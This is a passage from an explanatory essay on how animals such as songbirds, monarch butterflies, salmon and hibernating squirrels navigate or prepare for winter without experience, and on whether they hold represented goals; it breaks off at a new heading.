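Small songbirds have also changed course to compensate for displacement. Thorup, Ortvad and colleagues (2011), in *Juvenile Songbirds Compensate for Displacement to Oceanic Islands during Autumn Migration*, caught young blackcaps, garden warblers and willow warblers in Denmark and flew them 1,100 km to the Faroe Islands in the Atlantic. In test cages in Denmark, the birds had pointed southwest (236°). In the same kind of cage on the Faroes, they pointed south-southeast (168°), and when the team released 13 of them with radio transmitters, they left towards the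 east-southeast (102°). Young birds that the wind had apparently blown to the islands also left towards the south-southeast.

The wind may have exaggerated the displaced birds' eastward departures, since it blew eastwards on average when they took off, but it can't have affected the results from caged birds. The islands don't seem to make every bird fly east, because other species that normally migrate southeast left in westerly directions. But the team could follow the released birds for only about 7 km on average, and couldn't tell whether they were heading for the winter range or back to Denmark. A very crude rule such as "if you are too far west, fly more to the east" would also produce these results.

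Rabøl and Thorup also combined the results of many published cage experiments and found that young birds tended to respond to displacement. Birds that could see the stars adjusted their direction, while birds tested under cloud kept their original direction or reversed it.

Rabøl argues that the starlings' failure is a poor guide to species with long and complicated routes, because starlings migrate only a short distance. The white-crowned sparrows may have failed because they were moved too far. If a young bird recognises only certain places along its route, a move of 3,700 km could take it beyond all of them. The cuckoos' slow response fits this idea, because they would have had to fly some way before reaching a place they recognised. A slow response can't explain the starlings' failure, however, since people were still finding the young ones in the wrong place in December and January.

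### Fattening for a desert they have never seen

Researchers have tested what young birds might recognise by keeping them in cages and changing the magnetic field around them. The strength of the Earth's magnetic field and its angle to the ground vary from place to place, so electric coils can expose a bird in Sweden to the field found in Egypt.

In 2001, Thord Fransson and colleagues experimented on thrush nightingales, which cross the Sahara on their way south. They caught young birds in Sweden and changed the magnetic field around them in steps over several days to imitate a journey to northern Egypt. These birds gained more weight than others kept in Sweden's normal magnetic field. Extra fat makes a bird slower to dodge predators, so carrying a lot of it is useful only before a long stretch without food. The birds had never been to Egypt, and both groups had the same food, so they must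 have inherited some response to the magnetic conditions at the desert's edge.

The same group then repeated the experiment at two points in the season. Birds tested in early August again fattened more in the Egyptian field. In the second trial, two weeks later, all the birds fattened in either field. The date alone can apparently trigger fattening, perhaps because a late bird has no time to wait for a signal.

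Northern wheatears gave a conflicting result. Bulte and colleagues exposed one group to changing magnetic fields that simulated a journey from northern Europe to western Africa, and kept another in the field of northern Germany. The birds kept in the German field were more restless. Chernetsov and Utvenko write that these birds also put on more fuel, but Bulte and colleagues concluded in the title of their paper that the field affected restlessness "but not fueling". They interpreted the extra restlessness as the birds trying to catch up because they were behind schedule. If so, a wheatear compares where it is with where it should be on that date, which requires considerably more than responding to Egypt's magnetic field on reaching it. This explanation is also harder to refute, since a change in either direction could count as evidence for some kind of inherited magnetic knowledge.

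Other results have not held across species. Caged garden warblers changed direction without any change in the magnetic field, but pied flycatchers tested by the same research group did so properly only if they were exposed to the fields they would meet on migration in southern Iberia and northern Africa. In flycatchers, the change of direction seems to depend on location as well as date.

Songbirds that cross the magnetic equator face another problem. Their magnetic compass distinguishes "towards the equator" from "towards the pole" by the slope of the field lines, which are horizontal at the magnetic equator. A bird that kept flying "towards the equator" after crossing it would turn back. In one experiment, garden warblers spent two days in a horizontal field and were then returned to the normal field in Germany. They pointed north (353°), while birds without this treatment pointed south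 (169°). The treated birds had switched to "towards the pole", which would have kept them going south after crossing the magnetic equator in Africa. But when a team including Utvenko and Chernetsov tried a horizontal field on marsh warblers and spotted flycatchers, neither species switched. American bobolinks kept heading south through a simulated crossing, but they were under planetarium stars and may have been following those instead.

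Chernetsov and Utvenko conclude that the clock-and-compass theory needs revising. They propose that many first-time migrants check their progress against inherited beacons, magnetic or otherwise. In their account, a young bird leaves home using local smells and landmarks, then follows its compass. Magnetic beacons before the great barriers prompt it to refuel or change course, and near the end it looks for the kind of habitat its species winters in. They present this as speculation and note that researchers have often not repeated each other's experiments. There is good evidence for a few such responses in particular species, but it is still a guess that any one species uses a system of beacons along its whole route.

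### Does a beacon stand for a destination?

Suppose someone is driving across an unfamiliar country with a list of instructions from a friend. One of them is "when you see the white church, fill the tank". The friend wrote this because there are no petrol stations for the next 500 km. The driver fills the tank at the right moment even if she doesn't know what the road ahead is like or where she is going.

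The thrush nightingale's response could work the same way. The magnetic field at the edge of the desert sets off heavy feeding, and the bird benefits days or weeks later, when it crosses the sand. The field indicates where the bird is now. An internal state that means "here is the place to eat" does not stand for an outcome the bird has yet to reach, so it is not a represented goal.

Beacons can also change a bird's direction, and the difference is less obvious in this case. Morford, Wynn and colleagues (2025) distinguish discrete from continuous maps in *Map and compass navigation*. The simplest discrete maps are look-up tables of signposts, like the one that hatchling loggerhead turtles seem to use as they circle the North Atlantic. An animal with a continuous map uses gradients, such as those in the magnetic field, to work out the direction to its goal from places that neither it nor its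 ancestors ever visited. In the earlier formula, this animal flies in the direction G − P, so it needs a stored destination G and an estimate of its present position P, neither of which an animal with signposts needs.

A bird that inherited a separate heading for every square on the map, each pointing to Angola, would return to its route from anywhere, just like a bird that stored Angola as its goal. The two could be distinguished by changing the goal. In an animal that stores a goal, a single update would change every heading, while an animal that stores a table of headings would have to replace them one at a time. Nobody knows how to give a first-time migrant a new goal, so this experiment can't yet be done.

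A magnetic stop sign is a more difficult case. Reed warblers returning in spring appear to hold a compass direction until they meet a particular magnetic angle, which they learned at home. Such a bird carries a stored value for a place it has not reached yet, much as a thermostat has a set point. Whether this value is a represented goal depends on how the bird uses it. If the bird only stops when the angle it meets matches the stored one, then it steered by its compass heading and used the stored value only to end the flight. If it overshoots and turns back, it is using the value to choose its direction and can fairly be said to have a target.

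Chernetsov and Utvenko also mention young Eleonora's falcons, which migrate without adults and persistently try to cross the Mozambique Channel to Madagascar, where the species winters. They take this as a sign that the falcons have some inborn knowledge of land beyond the water. They may be right, but a falcon that just kept persistently to one heading would behave the same way, and nobody has tested this by moving one to the far side of Madagascar to see if it comes back.

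### A journey longer than a life

Each autumn, monarch butterflies from southern Canada and the northern and eastern United States fly up to 4,000 km to a few patches of fir forest high in the mountains of central Mexico. The journey takes about 90 days, according to *Varieties of visual navigation in insects*. In spring the survivors mate and fly only as far north as the southern United States, where the females lay their eggs. The next two to four generations spread over the rest of the summer range, and in autumn distant descendants of the previous year's migrants fly to Mexico. These butterflies have never been to the forest before and cannot follow any that have.

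The butterflies steer mainly by the sun. Because the sun moves across the sky, a monarch that kept it at a constant angle would fly in a curve, so the butterfly has to adjust the angle through the day. *The diversity of lepidopteran spatial orientation strategies* (Grob, Farnworth and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers demonstrated this by shifting the butterflies' internal clocks. Monarchs tested at noon with their clocks still on morning time held the angle to the sun that would have been right in the morning, so they flew the wrong way. The clock they use for this adjustment is in their antennae, and monarchs with their antennae removed or painted black could no longer find their normal direction. Under cloud, monarchs can use a magnetic compass instead.

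In a study published in 2013, Henrik Mouritsen and colleagues tested whether monarchs have a map as well as a compass, which gives only a direction. In a flight simulator in Guelph, Ontario, the butterflies flew south-southwest, towards Mexico. The team then took monarchs 2,500 km west to Calgary, Alberta, and tested them again. The Mexican forests now lay to the south-southeast, but the butterflies still flew south-southwest, much as Perdeck's young starlings kept to their original direction after being moved.

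Random errors of even 190 km would scatter the butterflies far beyond the forests. Geography may partly explain how so many of them still reach such a small area. In an account from the University of Oldenburg, Mouritsen describes the Rocky Mountains, the Atlantic and the Gulf of Mexico as a funnel that channels the monarchs towards their winter quarters. He doubts that the funnel and the sun compass are enough for them to find the right trees, and suggests that smell may help at the end.

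Other monarch researchers, Oberhauser, Taylor and colleagues (2013), responded in *Are monarch butterflies true navigators* that the question was still open. Mouritsen, Derbyshire and colleagues (2013) answered in *Reply to Oberhauser et al* that monarchs are "almost certainly not true navigators". At least one good reason for caution is that a tethered butterfly shows only which way it sets off, so the test would miss late course corrections like those of the adult starlings and the young cuckoos.

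Shively-Moore, Matter and Guerra (2025), in *Monarch butterflies (Danaus plexippus) only use magnetic cues for migratory directionality*, tested whether monarchs use the Earth's magnetic field to tell when they have reached or passed their wintering forests. They caught 23 autumn migrants near Cincinnati and used coils to expose each one to the magnetic fields of three places in turn: Acapulco, about three days' flight south of the forests; the forests themselves; and San Luis Potosí, about three days' flight north of them. Monarchs with a magnetic map should have turned north in the Acapulco field, and monarchs that use the forests' field as a signal to stop should have lost their direction in it. The butterflies headed towards the equator in all three fields.

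This is fairly strong evidence against a magnetic target, at least one that works within a five-minute trial. The experiment did not test cues from smell, temperature or the look of the trees, which were all missing from the laboratory.

### What turns a monarch round

Monarchs that fly south in autumn must turn north again to breed in Texas the following spring. Guerra and Reppert (2013), in *Coldness Triggers Northward Flight in Remigrant Monarch Butterflies*, found that cold triggers this reversal. When they exposed autumn migrants early to cold like that of the Mexican mountains, the butterflies' sun compass switched from south to north. Migrants kept in autumn-like warmth still flew south when tested the next spring, while wild monarchs were flying north.

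Shively-Moore and colleagues found that the magnetic compass reverses too. Ten monarchs that had pointed towards the equator switched to pointing towards the pole after 24 days at 11°C by day and 4°C by night. Four that stayed warm did not change direction. The comparison group is tiny, but the result agrees with the earlier one.

This is another example of cue substitution. Cold in an Ohio incubator makes the butterfly head north, even though it is far from the fir forests of Mexico. The monarch doesn't have to know that it has arrived, or that milkweed for its caterpillars will soon be growing in Texas. Cold normally comes after the southward flight and before the spring, so a butterfly that reverses direction after a cold spell will usually do so in the right place at the right time. Shively-Moore and colleagues warn that if the winter forests became too warm, monarchs might continue south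 in spring.

Nobody has yet identified the signal that makes a monarch stop in the forest. Grob and colleagues list the smell of the firs as a candidate, and report preliminary work on a comparable smell in the caves of the Australian bogong moth. These moths fly up to 1,000 km to a few cool mountain caves that they have never visited. The experiments in *Bogong moths use a stellar compass for long-distance navigation at night* showed that they use the stars to hold their inherited direction. In *The multisensory basis of long-distance migration in monarch butterflies and bogong moths*, Warrant and Maleszka argue that both insects use vector navigation and start each new leg when they detect a local cue that they recognise innately. Chernetsov and Utvenko propose something similar for birds. Warrant and Maleszka add that the insects may pass on their recognition of the cues through chemical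 marks on the DNA, but this is so far only a hypothesis.

A monarch may inherit a migratory direction without developing it. Butterflies reared indoors often show no common direction in flight simulators. Wilcox and colleagues released some with radio transmitters and argued in *Captive-reared migratory monarch butterflies show natural orientation when released in the wild* that they regained the inherited direction outdoors. Davis (2021) disagreed about where those butterflies had gone in *Captive-reared migratory monarchs fly in the wrong direction*. Either way, some experience outdoors seems to help the inherited programme work.

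In one sense, a monarch clearly does have a goal. Beetz, Kraus and el Jundi (2023), in *Neural representation of goal direction in the monarch butterfly brain*, recorded from the brains of tethered monarchs flying under an artificial sun. Some neurons tracked the direction the butterfly was trying to keep. Their activity changed when the butterfly adopted a new direction, but not when the researchers disturbed its compass and its actual heading changed.

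These neurons seem to meet the definition of a represented goal, since they represent a heading that the butterfly steers to regain when it has strayed. But the outcome they represent is being on course, which the butterfly can achieve almost at once by turning. The benefit of holding that course in autumn comes months later, when the surviving monarchs breed in spring.

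## Salmon that return to the stream where they hatched

A salmon on its way to spawn is returning to a place it knew when it was very small, often several years earlier, whereas a migrating monarch has never been to the forest where it will spend the winter. The young salmon goes to sea on an inherited schedule, with inherited responses to the Earth's magnetic field, and later returns using what it learned about its home river.

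Salmon hatch in river gravel. Most kinds spend a year or two in fresh water and one to five years at sea, then return to breed, usually in the river they came from. Pink salmon have a stricter timetable, leaving for the sea soon after they emerge from the gravel and breeding at two years old.

| Stage | What the fish does | What seems to guide it |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | Feeds and grows | Its own condition, measured against an inherited threshold |
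| Smolt | Changes for salt water, swims downstream | Season and hormones; it also memorises odours on the way |
| Ocean | Feeds, often far from home | Inherited responses to magnetic fields |
| Maturation | Turns back towards the coast | Probably a memory of the magnetic field at the river mouth |
| Return | Swims up the river | Remembered odours |

### Leaving the stream

Brown trout, close relatives of Atlantic salmon, show most clearly how a fish comes to leave, because some go to sea or to a lake while others in the same population stay in the river all their lives. Ferguson, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Anadromy, potamodromy and residency in brown trout Salmo trutta*, explain the difference by how a trout's physical condition, such as its energy reserves, compares with an inherited threshold. Indirect evidence suggests that about half of the variation within a population is genetic.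 The threshold is much like the critical weight in Sota's account of cicadas. The trout only has to register its current state, and doesn't have to compare the food and predators in the river with those in the sea.

A young salmon ready for the sea is called a smolt. While its body changes to cope with salt water, it becomes especially good at learning smells. Haraldstad, Forseth and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical support for sequential imprinting during downstream migration in Atlantic salmon*, cite evidence that this sensitive period in Atlantic salmon comes 21 to 28 days after the change begins. They report that tagged salmon return to the place where people released them as smolts, not to the river their parents came from. Adults moved to a new river after spawning cannot learn the way back to it.

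Salmon learn odours by imprinting, which Morford and colleagues describe as an inherited predisposition combined with very constrained learning. The odours a salmon learns depend on where it is when it imprints.

### Headings for an unfamiliar ocean

A smolt that reaches the sea still has to find feeding grounds that may be thousands of kilometres away. In *An Inherited Magnetic Map Guides Ocean Navigation in Juvenile Pacific Salmon* (2014), Nathan Putman and colleagues tested whether it inherits anything that helps it find them. They took young Chinook salmon that had been raised in an Oregon hatchery and had never been to sea, and used electric coils to expose them to the magnetic fields of distant places. Fish in a field from the north of the species' ocean range swam south-southwest on average, and fish in a field from the south swam north. In the ocean, both responses would keep them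 within their feeding range.

Those results fit an inherited response to particular fields, but they don't show what the response is for. A fish could be heading home, toward the middle of its range, or along the usual migration route. Putman, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *A sense of place*, chose two places in the Gulf of Alaska where these possibilities predict different headings. They tested 100 young pink salmon from a hatchery in Washington State, half in each place's magnetic field.

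Fish given the magnetic field of the northern location headed southwest on average (213°), although home lay to the southeast. Fish given the southern location's field headed roughly east-southeast (109°), although home lay to the northeast. Both headings are close to the direction in which tagged wild fish migrate through the area, but the tagged fish were several months older.

Individual fish scattered widely. On a scale where 0 means that headings are spread evenly round the compass and 1 means that they are identical, the two groups scored 0.28 and 0.24. The southern group's average heading was not quite statistically significant on its own (P = 0.06), though the difference between the groups was. The northern group is also better evidence that the fish weren't heading home, because its average heading was much further from the homeward course. This weak tendency could still matter to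 a fish that spends months at sea, since it would have many chances to correct its course.

None of this requires a picture of the feeding grounds. The fish could be using signposts, like young loggerhead turtles.

The Earth's magnetic field slowly changes, so an inherited response to it that suited a fish's distant ancestors might now send the fish the wrong way. In *Magnetic maps in animal navigation*, Lohmann, Goforth and colleagues (2022) think that natural selection keeps the responses up to date, because fish that stray into water that is too warm or too cold soon die. They add that the field a fish grows up in also seems to affect its responses, in ways nobody yet understands, so the responses may not be entirely inherited.

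### Responses that outlast the journey

Some populations of Atlantic salmon settled in fresh water many generations ago and no longer go to sea. In 2018, a team including David Noakes of Oregon State University tested fish from one such population in simulated ocean magnetic fields. According to the university, the fish could still use the magnetic field as a map. Putman and colleagues interpreted the result more narrowly, as a sign that the fish could tell whether they were too far north or too far south.

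If that is right, these salmon have kept a response to an ocean that neither they nor their recent ancestors ever entered. Selection could have favoured the response when the population still migrated to sea, and then been too weak to remove it. The response would no longer serve a function, as with the young cuckoos' long sea crossings.

However, *Sense of doubt* (2023) points out that the magnetic field at the test site almost exactly matched the field at the salmon's ancestral home, so nobody can say which of the two places the fish were orienting by. If salmon are slightly less sensitive to magnetic fields than the critique first assumes, some of the simulated fields could match places in either the Atlantic or the Pacific, and a fish couldn't identify the place from its field and respond correctly.

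The magnetic sense may also still be useful in fresh water. The same researchers found that salmon larvae use the magnetic field when they emerge from the gravel. Many landlocked salmon also migrate, to a lake rather than the sea. In *Spatiotemporal patterns of dissolved free amino acids in New England rivers*, Minkoff, Ardren and colleagues calculate from earlier records that 96% of the returning salmon stocked as smolts in two tributaries of Lake Champlain went back to the right river. Only the responses to ocean fields would have lost their function, and these may be changing. *Nonanadromous and anadromous Atlantic salmon differ in orientation responses to magnetic displacements* (2020) reports that landlocked and sea-going fish no longer respond in the same way.

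In a simpler case, Ferguson and colleagues describe how trout in Denmark's Limfjord still leave by the old eastern outlet, although a western one opened in 1825. The eastern route still gets them to the sea, so the habit may do them little harm, but it dates from a time when there was no other outlet.

### Two ways round Vancouver Island

Inherited responses could keep a salmon in the right part of the ocean, but they can't easily guide each fish to its own river. The leading explanation for this part of the journey is that a salmon learns the magnetic field where it first enters the sea and looks for the same field when it returns. Lohmann and Lohmann (2019) propose this for both salmon and sea turtles in *Geomagnetic imprinting in sea turtles and salmon*.

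Sockeye salmon returning to the Fraser River in British Columbia provide a natural test because they have to go around Vancouver Island, either to the north through Queen Charlotte Strait or to the south through the Strait of Juan de Fuca. If a fish is looking for the magnetic field strength it learned at the river mouth, it should be more likely to take the northern route when the current strength at the northern entrance is close to the one it learned, and the southern route when the current strength at the southern entrance is close to it.

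The Earth's magnetic field drifts enough to change these differences over the years. *Evidence for Geomagnetic Imprinting as a Homing Mechanism in Pacific Salmon* (Putman et al., 2013) compared this drift with 56 years of fishery records. The more the field at an entrance differed from the field at the river mouth, the smaller the share of fish that used that entrance. This resembles a displacement test in which the target moves instead of the fish.

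This is only a correlation. The field drifts slowly and fairly steadily, so 56 years of records contain far fewer than 56 independent tests, and anything else that changed gradually over that period could produce a similar pattern. Sea temperature also matters, as more fish come round the north in warm years. A similar analysis of pink salmon over five decades gives the magnetic explanation some support. Putman and colleagues report that magnetic drift explained nearly 50% of the variation in the routes of those fish, while temperature, currents and odours explained none of it.

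The sockeye are probably not just retracing their outward journey. According to *Variability in Migration Routes Influences Early Marine Survival of Juvenile Salmon Smolts*, fewer than 2% of the smolts researchers tracked through the strait outside the Fraser left by Juan de Fuca, the southern route, and most turned north. An adult that returns by Juan de Fuca is therefore probably swimming through water it has never been in.

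### The scented streams

Once a salmon is near its river, it switches to navigating by smell. Arthur Hasler and Warren Wisby proposed in the early 1950s that young salmon learn the odour of their home stream and follow it back as adults. This is hard to test with a natural odour, because a fish that returns home might be using some other feature of the stream.

Scholz, Horrall and colleagues (1976), in *Imprinting to chemical cues*, solved the problem with artificial odours. They exposed young coho salmon for a month and a half to either morpholine, an industrial chemical, or phenethyl alcohol, which smells of roses, and then released them in Lake Michigan. During the spawning migration 18 months later, they dripped morpholine into one stream and phenethyl alcohol into another, and counted the fish from each group that arrived. They also monitored 17 other places.

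Most of the morpholine fish that the team caught were in the morpholine stream, and most of the phenethyl alcohol fish were in the phenethyl alcohol stream. Each group acts as a control for the other, because if one stream had been more attractive to salmon, both groups should have preferred it. The fish can't have inherited the location of either stream, because coho are not native to Lake Michigan.

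The memory can form even earlier in pink salmon, which leave fresh water too soon to learn their river as older smolts. Bett, Hinch and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence of Olfactory Imprinting at an Early Life Stage in Pink Salmon*, exposed some to phenethyl alcohol while they were still living off their yolk sacs. Nearly two years later, the team tested the maturing fish one at a time in a Y-shaped tank with phenethyl alcohol flowing down one arm. The ten exposed fish spent more time in the scented arm, while 18 unexposed fish showed no preference. The sample was small and the result only just significant (P = 0.049), but the fish had spent their whole lives in captivity, so they can't have needed an ocean journey to respond to the odour.

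Artificial odours have worked less reliably in hatcheries. In one trial that Bett and colleagues review, coho that had grown up in morpholine-scented water returned in greater numbers when the hatchery added morpholine to its entrance. Similar trials with coho and Chinook found no effect, possibly because hatchery water already has its own mixture of smells, which a single extra chemical may not change enough to matter.

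Nobody knows which natural odours salmon learn. Amino acids are a leading candidate, since chum salmon preferred an artificial version of their home water, with the same mixture of amino acids, to water from other rivers. The fish didn't seem to notice when the most abundant amino acid was missing. But when Minkoff and colleagues looked for dissolved amino acids in New England salmon rivers, they found them at measurable concentrations only in the water between the grains of the riverbed, not in the flowing water. Some combinations differed between rivers and stayed similar from spring to autumn, as a homing signal would have to, but there were exceptions.

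### Learning the way down

According to the sequential imprinting hypothesis, salmon learn a series of odours on their way to the sea and look for them in reverse order on the way back. This would help because a salmon that knew only the smell of its birthplace could have trouble far downstream, where water from dozens of tributaries mixes.

Haraldstad and colleagues studied salmon migration at a hydropower dam on the River Nidelva in Norway. Smolts can pass the dam through a 2 km turbine tunnel or along the old riverbed, but returning adults have to use the riverbed. Between 2014 and 2017, the team tagged 4,236 wild smolts, and antennas later detected 199 of them as adults at the downstream end of the riverbed stretch. Of these, 147 had gone down the riverbed as smolts and 52 had apparently gone through the tunnel.

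The team estimated from a statistical model that about 82% of the riverbed fish that had spent one winter at sea reached the top, compared with 65% of the tunnel fish. Among fish that had spent two winters at sea, the estimates were about 65% and 43%. The tunnel fish had missed less than 3 km of river a year or more earlier.

The smolts chose their own routes, so the two groups might have differed in some other way. The tunnel fish may also have learned the tunnel as part of the way home and wasted time at its outlet, where most of the river's water comes out. That would still be an effect of imprinting, but the fish would have learned a wrong route rather than missed part of the right one. Salmon that people carried by barge past part of the Columbia River in North America as juveniles were more likely to end up in the wrong place as adults, which is consistent with the Norwegian study.

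### When does home become a goal?

A salmon stores something about its home stream long before using it to return. *Long-Term Olfactory "Memory" in Coho Salmon* (1973) supports this with recordings from the fish's olfactory bulbs, the part of the brain that first processes smells. Ten months after exposure to the chemical morpholine, the bulbs still responded to it more strongly than those of unexposed fish. This shows that exposure left a lasting trace, but the trace could be a heightened sensitivity to morpholine rather than a memory of a place.

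But a stored trace counts as a represented goal only if the animal also uses it to choose what to do. A woman may remember her childhood address for 40 years without ever trying to go back. She uses that memory to choose where to go only once she decides to visit.

The experiment with pink salmon in magnetic coils suggests that a young salmon is in a similar position. The fish were already old enough to have imprinted on home, but in simulated ocean fields they swam in directions that suited the outward migration. If home had been their goal at that age, the fish in the northern field should have swum southeast. This isn't conclusive, because they had been moved between tanks as juveniles and might not have learned a usable home field.

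A goal can persist while it is inactive. A man who plans to retire to Cornwall still has that goal when he is asleep. But his plan also affects what he does before he retires, such as how much he saves and whether he buys a house there. To show that a feeding salmon has its home river as a goal in this sense, researchers would need to find something it does at sea because of where that river is. Without such evidence, it is simpler to suppose that the fish doesn't use its memory of the river until it begins to mature.

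What maturation switches on is less certain. Bett and colleagues tested only fish that were close to breeding, so the experiment can't show that younger fish would have ignored the odour. Offering the odour to the same fish before and after they matured would be a better test.

If the magnetic imprinting hypothesis is right, a maturing salmon far out at sea has a represented goal, because it compares the magnetic field around it with a stored value and chooses a direction that reduces the difference. An adult starling uses its memory of its winter range in much the same way. The salmon's represented horizon is the length of the voyage home, perhaps weeks or months, even though the memory is years old.

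A salmon may need to represent less on the last part of the journey. It could get up a river by turning into whichever branch smells familiar and swimming against the current. It would use its memory to recognise the water it is already in, and might never represent the gravel where it hatched. Similarly, people walking back from an unfamiliar restaurant often recognise each corner when they reach it, although they couldn't have described the route beforehand.

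The scented streams also show that the coho remembered an odour, since they went to water containing the right chemical whether or not it was a good place to lay eggs. They might have been using the odour as a sign of good spawning ground, but the experiment gives no reason to think they had this further aim. In the wild, following the odour is enough, because a stream where a salmon survived its early life is likely to be fairly safe for its eggs.

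Choosing the right stream benefits a salmon's offspring. Pacific salmon die after spawning, and the young emerge from the gravel the following spring. An adult pink salmon therefore never meets its offspring, just as it never met its own parents. Whether the offspring survive makes no difference to the rest of the adult's life.

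## Hibernators that fatten before winter

A spawning salmon's choice of stream benefits only its offspring, but a young ground squirrel that fattens in late summer benefits a few months later, when it lives off the fat underground. Looking ahead would help the squirrel, but it has never lived through a winter.

Arctic ground squirrels, which live in Alaska, Canada and eastern Siberia, hibernate for six to nine months a year. According to *Coping with differences in snow cover*, the young first come above ground in late June or early July. Adult females start hibernating as early as late July, young females in the second half of September, and young males in early October. A young squirrel may still be fattening weeks after its mother goes underground, so it can't just copy her.

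A hibernating squirrel spends two or three weeks at a time in torpor, a state in which its metabolism falls to a few per cent of the normal rate and its body can cool to −2.9°C. It then warms itself to about 36°C for less than a day before cooling again.

Hibernators use energy to carry the fat they live on in winter. *Energy expenditure and body composition in a hibernator, the alpine marmot* (Ruf, Michel and colleagues, 2022) reports on 89 marmots that hunters had shot in Switzerland to control their numbers. Adults weighed 68% more in autumn than in spring. The food in their stomachs was also fattier in autumn (7.8% fat, against 4.2% earlier in the year), so they were apparently choosing richer food. But marmots with more fat and larger digestive organs used more energy even at rest. A marmot therefore uses extra energy in August for a benefit that comes over the next six or seven months,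 when it eats nothing, and in spring, when it uses the remaining fat to breed while snow still covers the ground.

### Which hibernators need a cue?

Ground squirrels and marmots are obligate hibernators, which means they hibernate every year even if nothing around them signals winter. Facultative hibernators hibernate only in response to conditions such as short days, cold or a lack of food. Some hibernators, including hamsters and chipmunks, also store food and eat it when they wake.

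Long days prevent the meadow jumping mouse from fattening, while short days make it stop breeding and gain weight. *Breeding and hibernation of captive meadow jumping mice (Zapus hudsonius)* suggests that relying on this cue lets mice born early and late in the summer all prepare at the right time of year, which they could not do if they started fattening at a fixed age.

Dormice also respond to day length. *Seasonal Expression of Avian and Mammalian Daily Torpor and Hibernation* reports that day length changed the use of torpor in dormice but not in 13-lined ground squirrels kept in the same conditions.

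Syrian hamsters are harder to classify. They need weeks of cold and short days before they will hibernate, but they stop after several months even if the laboratory stays cold and the days stay short. Nakagawa and Yamaguchi (2023), in *Spontaneous recurrence of a summer-like diel rhythm in the body temperature*, found that these hamsters also come out of hibernation with their daily rhythm set for the wrong season. Before hibernation, their body temperature peaked late in the night, as it normally does when days are short. Straight after hibernation, it peaked early in the night, as in summer, and took about four weeks to shift back. Hamsters that went through the same months without hibernating showed no such change.

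Nakagawa and Yamaguchi conclude that hibernation involves a programme that "anticipates" the day length at the time of emergence. A hamster that has spent the winter in a dark burrow comes out when the days are getting longer, so a summer daily rhythm would be useful in the wild. The laboratory hamsters had this rhythm even though it did not match the day length there. The "anticipation" may only be a daily rhythm that stops during hibernation and restarts in its summer form.

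### A year without seasons

Experimenters test whether squirrels need the seasons by keeping them in constant conditions. In the 1950s and 1960s, the physiologists Pengelley and Fisher kept golden-mantled ground squirrels at a constant temperature with 12 hours of light a day, and the squirrels continued to fatten, hibernate and wake in turn. Ruf and colleagues cite this work for the finding that many hibernators in constant conditions have a cycle of about 11 months. *Frequency-modulated timer regulates torpor–arousal cycles during hibernation in distinct small mammalian hibernators* (Gibo, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 13-lined ground squirrels and Siberian chipmunks hibernate about once a year even in constant cold and darkness.

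Arctic ground squirrels drift much further from the calendar. Rae, Baur and colleagues (2024) report in *Brain energy metabolism* that, without changes in day length, the squirrels follow a cycle of eight to nine months. A squirrel with an eight-and-a-half-month cycle that began hibernating on 1 September would begin again in mid-May, and then at the start of February.

If the squirrels were responding to a yearly signal that the experimenters had overlooked, their cycle should have stayed at 12 months. Because it drifted, they must have a circannual clock of their own, like the one that apparently made caged garden warblers change direction in autumn. In the wild, changing day length keeps the clock in step with the year.

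These results show that the squirrel doesn't need signs of winter to fatten, but they leave open whether it is preparing for a winter it expects. A squirrel kept for years in an unchanging room still fattens on schedule, though it has had plenty of time to discover that winter never comes. But it also hibernates and uses up its fat each time, so as far as it can tell, the fat may have been necessary every year.

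The timing seems to be largely inherited. Grabek, Cooke and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic variation drives seasonal onset of hibernation in the 13-lined ground squirrel*, compared the date of first torpor in 72 squirrels from a breeding colony with how closely the squirrels were related. They estimated that genetic differences explained between 61% and 100% of the variation in date remaining after they allowed for sex, year and when each squirrel entered the cold room. The upper end is hard to believe, because most of the related animals were littermates, which share a womb and a nest as well as genes, and the analysis could have counted some effects of early life as genetic. Even so, earlier work had found that food withdrawal, shorter days and falling temperatures had little or only modest influence on the date.

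### A hamster's winter timer

Researchers understand the seasonal timer best in the Djungarian hamster, which isn't a true hibernator. It prepares for winter by losing weight, so that it needs less food, and in winter it goes into torpor for only part of each day.

In *Hypothalamic deiodinase type-3 establishes the period of circannual interval timing in mammals*, Stewart, Liddle and colleagues (2026) moved male hamsters from 16 hours of light a day to 8 and kept them there for up to 32 weeks. The room stayed at 21°C and the hamsters could eat as much as they liked. By week 12 they were eating 30% less and had lost 20% of their weight. In a second experiment, the loss was about 30%. The hamsters grew white winter coats and went into daily torpor between weeks 12 and 20. After that they began to gain weight, although they still had only 8 hours of light a day, and after week 28 they had their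 summer coats again.

This is an interval timer, not a circannual clock. It works like an egg timer, in that short days start it and it then runs for about seven months, but a hamster that stays in long days never starts it. Stewart and colleagues describe the mechanism roughly as follows:

1. In long days, the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that regulates body weight and temperature, contains plenty of the thyroid hormone T3. This keeps a gene called *Sst* fairly quiet.
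2. Short days increase the activity of another gene, *Dio3*, in cells called tanycytes that line a fluid-filled cavity in the hypothalamus. The enzyme made from *Dio3* breaks down T3.
3. With less T3, *Sst* becomes more active. Its product, somatostatin, inhibits growth, and the hamster loses weight.
4. Months later, the activity of both genes returns to its summer level and the hamster gains weight.

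A single injection of T3 reduced *Sst* activity in hamsters living in short days, which supports the third step. To test whether *Dio3* affects the length of the cycle, the team injected gene-editing material into the brains of four hamsters and a harmless version into six others. The editing worked in three of the four, and their cycle of weight loss and recovery took about 27 weeks, compared with 32 weeks in the controls.

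Three animals is a very small sample, and the controls' 32-week cycle was as long as the experiment itself, so their real cycle could have been longer. The edited hamsters started losing weight more slowly, regained it sooner and never turned completely white. Their timer may have run fast, as Stewart and colleagues think, or they may have responded more weakly to short days and recovered sooner.

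Some hamsters do not respond to short days and stay at their summer weight. Four of these had almost no *Dio3* activity, which fits the proposed mechanism. But if such hamsters fail to register the short days, low *Dio3* would be a result of that failure rather than its cause. Stewart and colleagues also have not found what makes *Dio3* activity fall again while the days are still short, which an account of the timer would have to explain.

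It is unclear how much of this applies to ground squirrels. Thyroid hormone in the same brain region probably matters to many seasonal mammals, but Rae and colleagues emphasise adenosine, a substance that makes animals sleepy. About six weeks before its first torpor, a ground squirrel begins to sleep more and its normal body temperature drops by one or two degrees. When researchers gave arctic ground squirrels a drug that acts like adenosine in the brain, the squirrels cooled slightly in summer. Because the seasonal programme had changed how their brains responded to the drug, the same dose produced a state indistinguishable from natural torpor in a third of them in autumn and in all of them in midwinter.

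### Hunger and the season

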